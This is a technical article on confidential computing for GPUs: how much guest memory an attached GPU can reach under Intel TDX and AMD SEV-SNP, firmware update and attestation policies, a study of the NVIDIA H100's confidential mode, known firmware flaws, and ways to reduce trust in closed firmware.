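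With bounce buffers, the guest's driver still processes replies from the GPU, so hostile firmware could exploit a driver bug by sending a malformed reply. Hostile firmware on an accepted GPU could reach private memory without such a bug.

Write access to the guest's memory is especially dangerous. If the GPU can change the guest's kernel, the GPU's firmware can take control of the whole guest, including the program that checks the GPU's measurements. A remote user might not notice, because the launch measurement covers only the guest's initial state and would still be correct.

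The added risk depends on what the guest does. An inference server already sends its model and prompts to the GPU, so the main additional losses would be the encryption keys for its network connections and disks, and control of the guest itself. The added risk is much larger for a guest that keeps a company's databases in private memory and uses the GPU for one small task.

### How much private memory can the GPU access?

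#### Intel

On Intel's platform, a guest should assume that an accepted GPU can access all of the guest's private memory. The processor and the IOMMU share the guest's page tables, and under Intel's March 2023 architecture specification, the same permissions apply to both.

The GPU and the guest share translation tables for security. If the GPU had separate tables, the hypervisor might try to map an address to one page for the guest and a different page for the GPU. Sharing the tables prevents that, but it also means the guest can't give the GPU a smaller view of memory. This version of the specification doesn't support finer control, though it mentions a possible future feature, an additional layer of translation that a guest could use to restrict DMA.

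In an example from Intel's device guide, published a month earlier, the guest pins pages, or fixes them in place, when it allocates memory for DMA. The guide's reason for pinning is to keep the hypervisor from blocking the GPU's access to those pages. Although the example could suggest that the guest opens pages to the GPU one at a time, a guest shouldn't rely on pinning to keep the GPU out of its other pages.

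This also weakens the second barrier against premature DMA. A GPU that broke the rules might be able to read private pages after the guest accepts the DMA settings but before the interface starts.

A guest may be able to keep its keys out of the GPU's reach by assigning the GPU to a smaller virtual machine inside itself. Intel's TDX specification allows this assignment, and keys stored outside the smaller machine would be protected if the GPU's requests followed only that machine's page tables. Intel doesn't present the feature as a way to confine a GPU, so this use is an inference.

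#### AMD

On AMD's platform, the GPU has no access to private memory until the guest asks to enable DMA. According to AMD's firmware specification, the guest can choose several settings in that request:

- whether the GPU may read, write or do both
- which of the guest's privilege levels applies to the GPU's requests
- an address boundary, below which the IOMMU treats the GPU's requests as private and above which it treats them as shared

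The privilege level should allow the most precise control. SEV-SNP has four levels and records what each may do with each page of memory. The IOMMU checks the GPU's requests against these records, so a guest could assign the GPU a low level and open only its DMA buffers to that level.

For example, if a guest had 64 GiB of private memory and used 4 GiB for DMA buffers, this would reduce the memory the GPU could access from 64 GiB to 4 GiB. The specification doesn't describe this use of privilege levels, but it follows from how the check works. The guest's kernel would have to update the permissions whenever the driver allocated or released a buffer.

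A GPU that tried to reach a forbidden page would also cause a visible failure. When a request fails this page check, the root complex (the part of the processor that connects to PCIe) blocks all device traffic to and from that guest. The guest's other devices on the same root complex stop working too, and the host has to detach them all before it can clear the block. This keeps hostile firmware from trying one page after another unnoticed.

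### Firmware updates while the guest is running

The firmware a guest must trust can change after the guest accepts the GPU. Normally, the hypervisor detaches a device before updating it and reattaches it afterwards, but some devices can install an update without a reset. A draft interface specification from Intel (2026) supports these live updates because detaching a device in use, such as a network card, can cause delays.

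Two settings control how the device handles firmware updates. If the SPDM termination policy is 0, the device must end the secure session when an update takes effect, and if it is 1, the device decides whether to end the session. If the TDISP no-update flag is 1, the device must refuse updates while the interface is locked or running.

| Termination policy | No-update flag | Interface locked or running | Interface unlocked |
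|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The device may update, but this ends the session and puts the interface into ERROR | The device may update, but this ends the session |
| 0 | 1 | The device refuses the update | The device may update, but this ends the session |
| 1 | 0 | The device may update and decides whether the session continues | The device may update and decides whether the session continues |
| 1 | 1 | The device refuses the update | The device may update and decides whether the session continues |

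The firmware can change while the guest keeps using the GPU only if the policy is 1 and the flag is 0. If both are 0, an update interrupts the guest, which then has to repeat its checks.

The table of these combinations in Intel's 2023 guide shows the flag applying only in the locked state. The 2026 draft and the guide's own description of the interface report both state that it also applies in RUN. That must be the intended meaning, since the flag would be of little use if it stopped working as soon as the guest started the GPU.

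The hypervisor chooses both settings, but the guest can check them before it accepts the GPU. The termination policy is in the device information, and the no-update flag is in the interface report. The Intel draft advises the hypervisor to consult the guest's manifest first, to avoid choosing settings the guest will reject.

NVIDIA's current GPUs might not allow live firmware updates. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe hardware that prevents the GPU's firmware from being changed after it loads, until the next reset. If this protection covers all the firmware the guest depends on, an update would need a reset, which would stop the interface. The guest should still require the no-update flag, because later products could protect firmware differently.

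#### Should the guest freeze the firmware?

With the no-update flag set, the measurements that the guest checked should stay accurate for as long as it uses the GPU. But a serious firmware flaw discovered during a three-week training run remains unpatched until the guest releases the GPU.

One guest's choice can also delay a patch for others. AMD's specification treats the whole device as closed to updates if any guest's interface has the flag set. If eight guests shared a GPU and one had set the flag, the provider would have to detach that guest before patching the firmware for the other seven.

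Live updates deliver patches sooner, but the guest must then trust releases that it hasn't examined. The Intel draft limits this risk by requiring the device to reject firmware with a lower security version. The rule still allows some downgrades. In the earlier example, releases 12, 13 and 14 all had security version 5, so a host could replace release 14 with release 12. The device has to enforce the rule, so the guest also depends on the existing firmware to reject a bad replacement.

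For most inference servers, freezing the firmware and restarting for updates seems better. The model has to load again after a restart, but a provider can hide that delay by sending requests to another server. Live updates make more sense for a network card whose interruption would disconnect every user, or for a long job that can't save its progress.

#### Asking for fresh measurements

A guest that allows live updates needs to check the firmware again after accepting the GPU. In the Intel draft, it does so in these steps:

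1. The guest generates a random 32-byte nonce and asks the hypervisor for new device information.
2. The hypervisor has the TDX module request new certificates and measurements from the GPU through the SPDM session.
3. The hypervisor returns the results to the guest.
4. The guest checks that the results contain its nonce and that the signatures are valid.
5. The guest compares the measurements with its policy. If it no longer trusts the firmware, it asks the hypervisor to detach the GPU.

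The guest has to do more of the checking on later requests than it did the first time, because the TDX module keeps a hash of the original device information but doesn't calculate a new one. The guest must also confirm that the device certificate hasn't changed. Otherwise, the hypervisor could obtain valid new measurements from another GPU with better firmware.

Some certificates may change legitimately. Devices that use a scheme called DICE create an alias certificate that describes the current firmware. A firmware update changes the alias certificate but must not change the underlying device certificate.

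An update could also take effect while the guest is reading the measurements, in which case some values would describe the old firmware and others the new. Intel recommends that devices report whether the measurements changed during the reading. If they changed, the guest should discard the results and start again.

AMD's Secure Processor gives the guest a freshness flag, which shows whether the host obtained the measurements after attaching the interface. AMD explains that this flag and the no-update flag together let the guest conclude that the measurements will stay accurate while it uses the device. If updates are allowed, the freshness flag isn't enough, because it could still be set when the measurements predate the latest update. The guest would need to have the host collect new measurements with a new nonce.

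Repeated checks can limit the damage from bad firmware but can't prevent it. The requests in the Intel draft include no message to notify the guest of a firmware update, so a guest that checks every ten minutes could use the new firmware for nearly ten minutes before detecting the change. At the ordinary transfer speed of 55.5 GB per second that Yin and Wang measured, a GPU could copy 64 GiB of private memory in about 1.2 seconds.

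## How well founded is trust in GPU firmware, and how could less be needed?

Trust in NVIDIA's GPU firmware rests largely on NVIDIA's signature and reputation, because the company keeps the source code secret and publishes only outlines of how the firmware works. The most detailed public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed how the H100's confidential mode works by observing how NVIDIA's drivers communicate with the GPU.

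### The firmware behind confidential mode

The H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip, separate from the cores that run AI models. A confidential guest depends on the firmware of three of these processors and on the copy engines that move its data.

| Component | Role in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the signature on the GSP's firmware |
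| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU's resources, takes commands from the driver and answers SPDM messages |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks signed commands, decrypts data and erases memory |
| Copy engines | Encrypt data leaving the GPU's protected memory and decrypt data entering it |

NVIDIA identifies the processor that produces the attestation report as the FSP in a company talk but as SEC2 in its patents. The GPU's identity certificate corresponds to permanent boot code in a third processor, the GSP. Gu and colleagues argue that the choice makes no difference to security because all these processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is right for a customer who trusts the whole GPU, but one who wants to rely on only a small root of trust would need to know which code that root contains.

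The secure boot chain starts with the FSP and continues through the GSP to SEC2:

1. Permanent code in the FSP checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. Some boards have an external security chip that checks it too.
2. NVIDIA's driver in the guest puts two signed firmware images for the GSP into shared memory. One is a loader and the other is the GSP's resource manager.
3. The FSP copies the loader into the GPU, checks its signature and lets it run.
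4. The loader copies the resource manager into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer's forum post. The details of this step are hidden inside the chip.

The host can alter the images while they are in shared memory, but altered images would fail the signature checks. NVIDIA normally ships the GSP images with its driver, so a customer who chooses a driver also chooses the GSP firmware. TDISP probably needs a different arrangement. The host security manager connects to the GPU before the guest exists, so the firmware that responds would have to come from the card or the host.

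NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux kernel drivers and its attestation software, nvTrust. The firmware on the GPU's processors is closed source, as are the parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, that prepare a program's work inside the guest.

### How the researchers studied a closed system

Gu and colleagues gave a confidential guest one of the H100s in an AMD SEV-SNP server. They added logging to the open drivers and recorded which commands went to which processor. The CUDA software is closed, so they replaced OpenSSL, the cryptography library it uses, with a modified copy that recorded CUDA's encryption calls. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They also used the host to read the memory that the guest shares with the GPU, as a hostile hypervisor could.

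This method shows what crosses the boundary between the guest and the GPU, but not what the firmware does with it.

#### Keys and registers

The SPDM session gives the driver and the GPU a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys. Eight copy engines have four keys each, one for every combination of two directions and two privilege levels, for a total of 32. The GSP and SEC2 have six each. Separate keys limit what an attacker could decrypt with any one of them.

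The researchers also tested the firewall that restricts the host's access to the GPU's registers. Their program read the main 16 MiB register region in 4,194,304 reads of four bytes each. With confidential mode off, about 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, 1,042 did, a reduction of 99.7%.

The firewall therefore hides nearly everything the host could otherwise read. Gu and colleagues could not determine what most of the remaining registers do and called on NVIDIA to explain why the host needs them. The test covered only reads, so it doesn't show which registers the host can write to.

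#### Six data paths

The researchers identified six routes for data between the guest and the GPU, all using bounce buffers.

| Data | Protection | What remained exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Information about the command queue |
| The driver's memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents | Timing that may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | Encrypted contents | A pointer that changes when a fault occurs |
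| Operations on memory shared between CPU and GPU programs | Encrypted contents and signed setup commands | The state of the queue used for setup |
| Commands to erase GPU memory | Signed, but not encrypted | The commands and the signal that they have finished |
| CUDA programs and their data | Could not be fully determined | Unknown |

The exposed command queue is the most serious confirmed problem. A hostile host can watch when the driver sends commands, and may be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder them. The researchers demonstrated the exposure by reading the queue from the host, but they present the manipulation only as a possibility.

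The timing leak is coarser. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference to timing within the 8-to-256-byte range.

SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures but can't encrypt, so the signal it sends when it finishes erasing memory is unprotected. A host that forged this signal might make the driver treat the memory as clean too early. Erasure between tenants looks safer because SEC2 can reset the GPU, delete the keys and wipe the memory before the host can see it again.

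None of the confirmed leaks exposed a model's weights or a user's prompt. But weights and prompts travel over the CUDA path, which the researchers understood least. They saw the CUDA driver fetch encryption keys, and inferred the rest from what confidential mode would need. Asad and Grunseid's count of decryption calls on a B200 supports the inference for large transfers, but doesn't establish how CUDA protects smaller items, such as the arguments of a GPU program.

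Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper doesn't mention a reply. It notes that newer drivers use dedicated keys for memory erasure, whereas an earlier version reused a key from another task, but it doesn't attribute this change to the research.

#### Would TDISP fix these leaks?

The study did not test TDISP. It cites release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, which still list only bounce buffers for Hopper and Blackwell.

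TDISP should remove much of the exposure, though. With a bounce buffer, NVIDIA has to find every sensitive queue, pointer and signal in old software and protect each one separately. With direct access, the driver could keep all of them in private memory, and the encrypted link would protect them in transit. Someone monitoring the link could still learn from packet timing. The firmware would also gain access to private memory, so a firmware error could do more damage, although errors in the driver's encryption would matter less.

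### Known defects in NVIDIA's firmware

The public bulletins most relevant to confidential mode concern debug access. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a misconfiguration of the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the graphics card) that could let an attacker set an unsafe debug level. RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) lists Hopper HGX and DGX servers up to release 1.7.1 and Blackwell ones up to 1.2.0 as affected.

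The flaw is rated medium, at 4.2 out of 10, and its stated effect is denial of service, which confidential computing doesn't try to prevent. The detailed score also includes a small loss of integrity, but no loss of confidentiality. The flaw is in a sensitive place because a guest relies on the GPU to control debug access. It's unclear from the published description whether an attacker could use the flaw against a GPU already in confidential mode.

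GCVE's *CVE-2025-23302* (2025) describes a similar debug flaw in LS10, an NVSwitch chip. The flaw could matter more in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode than in a single-GPU mode, because Protected PCIe mode sends data through the switches unencrypted. Again, the only stated effect is denial of service.

Other recent flaws have a weaker connection to confidential mode:

- **B300 microcontroller.** Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) reports a low-severity flaw with a patch available. It affects a microcontroller in B300 systems, not the GPU's own security processors, so it probably threatens availability more than a guest's secrets.
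- **DGX Spark.** In November 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a critical flaw that gave privileged users access to protected parts of the chip. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes another serious flaw in the system's firmware. The DGX Spark has no confidential mode, so neither flaw affects it directly.
- **GPU drivers.** TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* covers 14 driver flaws, the worst rated 8.8. These are not in GPU firmware, but a confidential guest runs the driver and trusts it. The customer can update the driver without waiting for the cloud provider.
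- **Server management controllers.** NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws and nine working exploits in firmware that administrators use to control servers remotely. Confidential mode already treats this controller as hostile. The flaws make a compromised host more likely but shouldn't give that host access to the guest's data.

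None of these descriptions mentions theft of data from a GPU in confidential mode. This is only mildly reassuring, because flaws in closed firmware are harder for outsiders to find.

### The Eclypsium study

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker who controls the infrastructure under an AI model can change the model's answers. NVIDIA was a partner in the demonstration (Garland, 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*). The possible routes include firmware, memory controllers and attached devices, but *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that the host machine is the easiest target.

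*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a news report from Taipei, says Eclypsium researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In a second result, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would see no sign of it. Eclypsium used NVIDIA's platform but concluded that other hardware has the same problem. NVIDIA replied that strong memory access protections block this kind of attack.

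Confidential mode is one such protection. The processor keeps the hypervisor out of the guest's private memory, and the GPU's firewall keeps the host out of its protected memory. The study is therefore mainly an argument for using confidential mode against an attacker on the host. Confidential mode would not stop an attacker who controlled the GPU's own firmware, which can change the weights inside protected memory.

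Firmware has a gap similar to the "integrity gap" that Eclypsium's report describes in AI models. The report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), uses the term for the difference between the model that someone verified and the model that is running.

### Does a good measurement mean good firmware?

A measurement identifies the firmware but doesn't show whether it is secure. In the earlier example, release 11 had a serious flaw, but when the vendor issued the release, its signature was valid, its hash matched the newest reference manifest, and every guest would have accepted it. Guests could start rejecting it only after somebody found the flaw and the vendor raised the security version.

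NVIDIA's signature on firmware has not always meant that the code was sound. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes using a flaw in a signed module to remove the limits that NVIDIA had placed on a cryptocurrency-mining version of its A100 GPU. The A100 is older than confidential mode, so this is not evidence of a flaw in that mode.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that secure boot and hardware protection ensure that a GPU always runs "only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". These mechanisms can stop an attacker from replacing the firmware, but not from exploiting a bug in it, and an exploit needn't change any hash.

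A bad measurement isn't conclusive either. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and continue working. This legitimate repair changes the GPU's measurements, and NVIDIA warns in an advisory that older drivers may then fail attestation. A guest should still refuse a GPU with a bad measurement until someone finds the cause, but frequent false alarms could tempt an operator to loosen the policy.

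#### The case for measuring it anyway

Signed and measured firmware is still much safer than an unverified device. Without signature checks, anyone who controlled the host could load their own firmware onto the GPU. The checks force an attacker to find a flaw in one of the vendor's releases, steal a signing key or get the vendor's cooperation. Version numbers let customers reject a release after its flaws become known, and the vendor can revoke the certificate of a GPU whose key has leaked.

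The bulletin about the VBIOS debug flaw lists affected systems by HGX or DGX release number, such as 1.7.1. The GPU's attestation report instead gives its driver and VBIOS versions, such as VBIOS 96.00.61.00.01 on the test server that Gu and colleagues used. The customer needs NVIDIA's help to match the two numbering systems before writing a policy that rejects the flawed releases.

This is a convincing argument for attestation, but it doesn't by itself justify TDISP. A guest that uses a bounce buffer can check the same signatures and versions while the processor keeps the GPU out of the guest's private memory. Giving the firmware direct access to that memory is justified only if it brings a further benefit, such as faster transfers or fewer exposed queues.

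### How could the guest trust the firmware less?

Some measures would give customers better evidence about the firmware. Others would reduce the amount of code that has to be correct, or limit the damage if it isn't.

#### Published source code and reproducible builds

If NVIDIA published its firmware's source code, independent researchers could look for flaws and hidden functions. They would also need to know that the published code was the code on the GPU. A reproducible build provides that link, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file:

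1. A reviewer compiles the published source.
2. The reviewer calculates the hash of the result, leaving out the vendor's signature, which nobody else can reproduce.
3. The reviewer compares this hash with the one in the vendor's manifest.
4. The guest checks that the GPU reports the same hash.

The customer would no longer have to take NVIDIA's word for what the firmware contains, but would still have to trust the chip itself, including its permanent boot code. Reviewers could also still miss bugs.

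The H100 study suggests that publishing source code makes outside analysis much easier. The researchers could analyse five of the six data paths in some detail because the kernel drivers are open, but the sixth remained largely unexplained because the CUDA software is closed. Secrecy is also an imperfect defence, since Krohn's team found a flaw even though the firmware files it analysed were encrypted.

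NVIDIA's shipping GPUs don't offer this for their security firmware. The company's open drivers and verifier are useful, but they run on the guest's side of the connection.

#### Caliptra and other open roots of trust

Caliptra is a design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their products. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared data-centre designs. Caliptra protects a device's identity, measures the device's firmware at startup and signs the results. It is open source, so anyone can inspect Caliptra's own circuit design and firmware.

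Using Caliptra on a GPU would remove the need to trust a secret design to produce the evidence. A customer could be more confident that a reported hash was accurate and that later firmware couldn't forge it. But it wouldn't make the measured firmware safer. The code that separates guests, handles link keys and writes the interface report would be as closed as before. The customer would also have to trust the manufacturer to build the published design without changes.

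Hopper's chain of trust starts with NVIDIA's own FSP and, on some boards, the external Microchip controller, not with Caliptra. For Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur again describe a root of trust on the GPU, but they don't present it as an open design. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but that doesn't mean a particular NVIDIA GPU contains it. For accelerators from other companies, a customer should check whether the vendor confirms that the specific chip contains Caliptra.

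#### Outside review through SAFE

A vendor that won't publish its source code can still show it to an independent reviewer. The Open Compute Project's SAFE programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) organises such reviews. An approved security firm examines a device's firmware and writes a short public report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists the security problems that remain.

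The hash makes the report useful for attestation because a guest could refuse any GPU whose measured firmware didn't match a release that a reviewer had examined. The customer would then depend on both the vendor and the reviewer, instead of the vendor alone.

Reviewers have limited time and can miss flaws, and a vendor that pays for a review may influence its scope. Each firmware release also needs its own review, because a strict guest would otherwise have to accept either an approved release with a known flaw or a patched release that nobody outside the vendor had examined.

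Gu and colleagues' independent study is valuable, but it can't replace such a review because the researchers had no access to the firmware's source code. A SAFE report on another NVIDIA product or an older release wouldn't be enough either. For any shipping accelerator, a published report has to match the hash that the device returns. Even then, a review of NVIDIA's bounce-buffer mode might not cover the code for TDISP.

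#### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input. A device security manager is a promising candidate because TDISP gives it only four states and a small set of messages. A proof could establish these properties, among others:

- The interface sends trusted DMA only in RUN.
- It enters RUN only if the start request contains the nonce from the current lock.
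- It returns to CONFIG_UNLOCKED only after it has erased the guest's data.

It is harder to prove that the GPU keeps guests apart. One way to define this is that guest B's secret data hasn't leaked to guest A if everything A can observe is identical in two runs of the GPU that differ only in that data. A proof would have to cover shared memory, caches and job scheduling, as well as the TDISP messages. It would be harder still if what A can observe included timing.

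The firmware is also large. Gu and colleagues found encodings for 1,588 types of command to the GSP's resource manager, and proving such a large system correct would be very difficult. A more realistic design would put the security manager in a small, separate program and have the hardware stop the resource manager from overriding it.

A successful proof would rule out many coding errors. It would still depend on the hardware, the compiler and the specification being correct, and specifications also contain mistakes. TDISP 1.0, for example, appears to have conflicting rules for unprotected MMIO, so the people writing the proof would have to choose an interpretation.

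Nertney and Mandakolathur describe immutability and formal verification as the foundation of a root of trust. Their statement covers only the first link in the chain of trust and doesn't give customers a proof they can inspect for the GPU's whole security manager. NVIDIA also hasn't listed a mode that uses TDISP, so its customers can't yet run a formally verified TDISP security manager, even if the company has worked on one internally.

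#### Narrower access to memory

The remaining approach is to assume the firmware may be bad and limit what it can access. If a guest opens only its DMA buffers to the GPU, hostile firmware can't directly read the guest's disk keys or change its kernel. It can still steal or alter the weights and prompts that the GPU processes.

This protection depends more on the server's processor than on the GPU. AMD's privilege levels may allow it, while Intel's 2023 design doesn't. NVIDIA's shipping modes are stricter than either because they use bounce buffers.

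A customer who wants TDISP can get some of the same benefit by splitting the work between two confidential guests. One guest keeps the customer's database and long-term keys and never accepts a GPU. The other accepts the GPU, runs the model and receives only the records needed for each request, over an encrypted connection. This adds a network transfer and another guest to maintain, but the customer can do it without finer DMA controls and without waiting for NVIDIA to publish or prove anything about its firmware.
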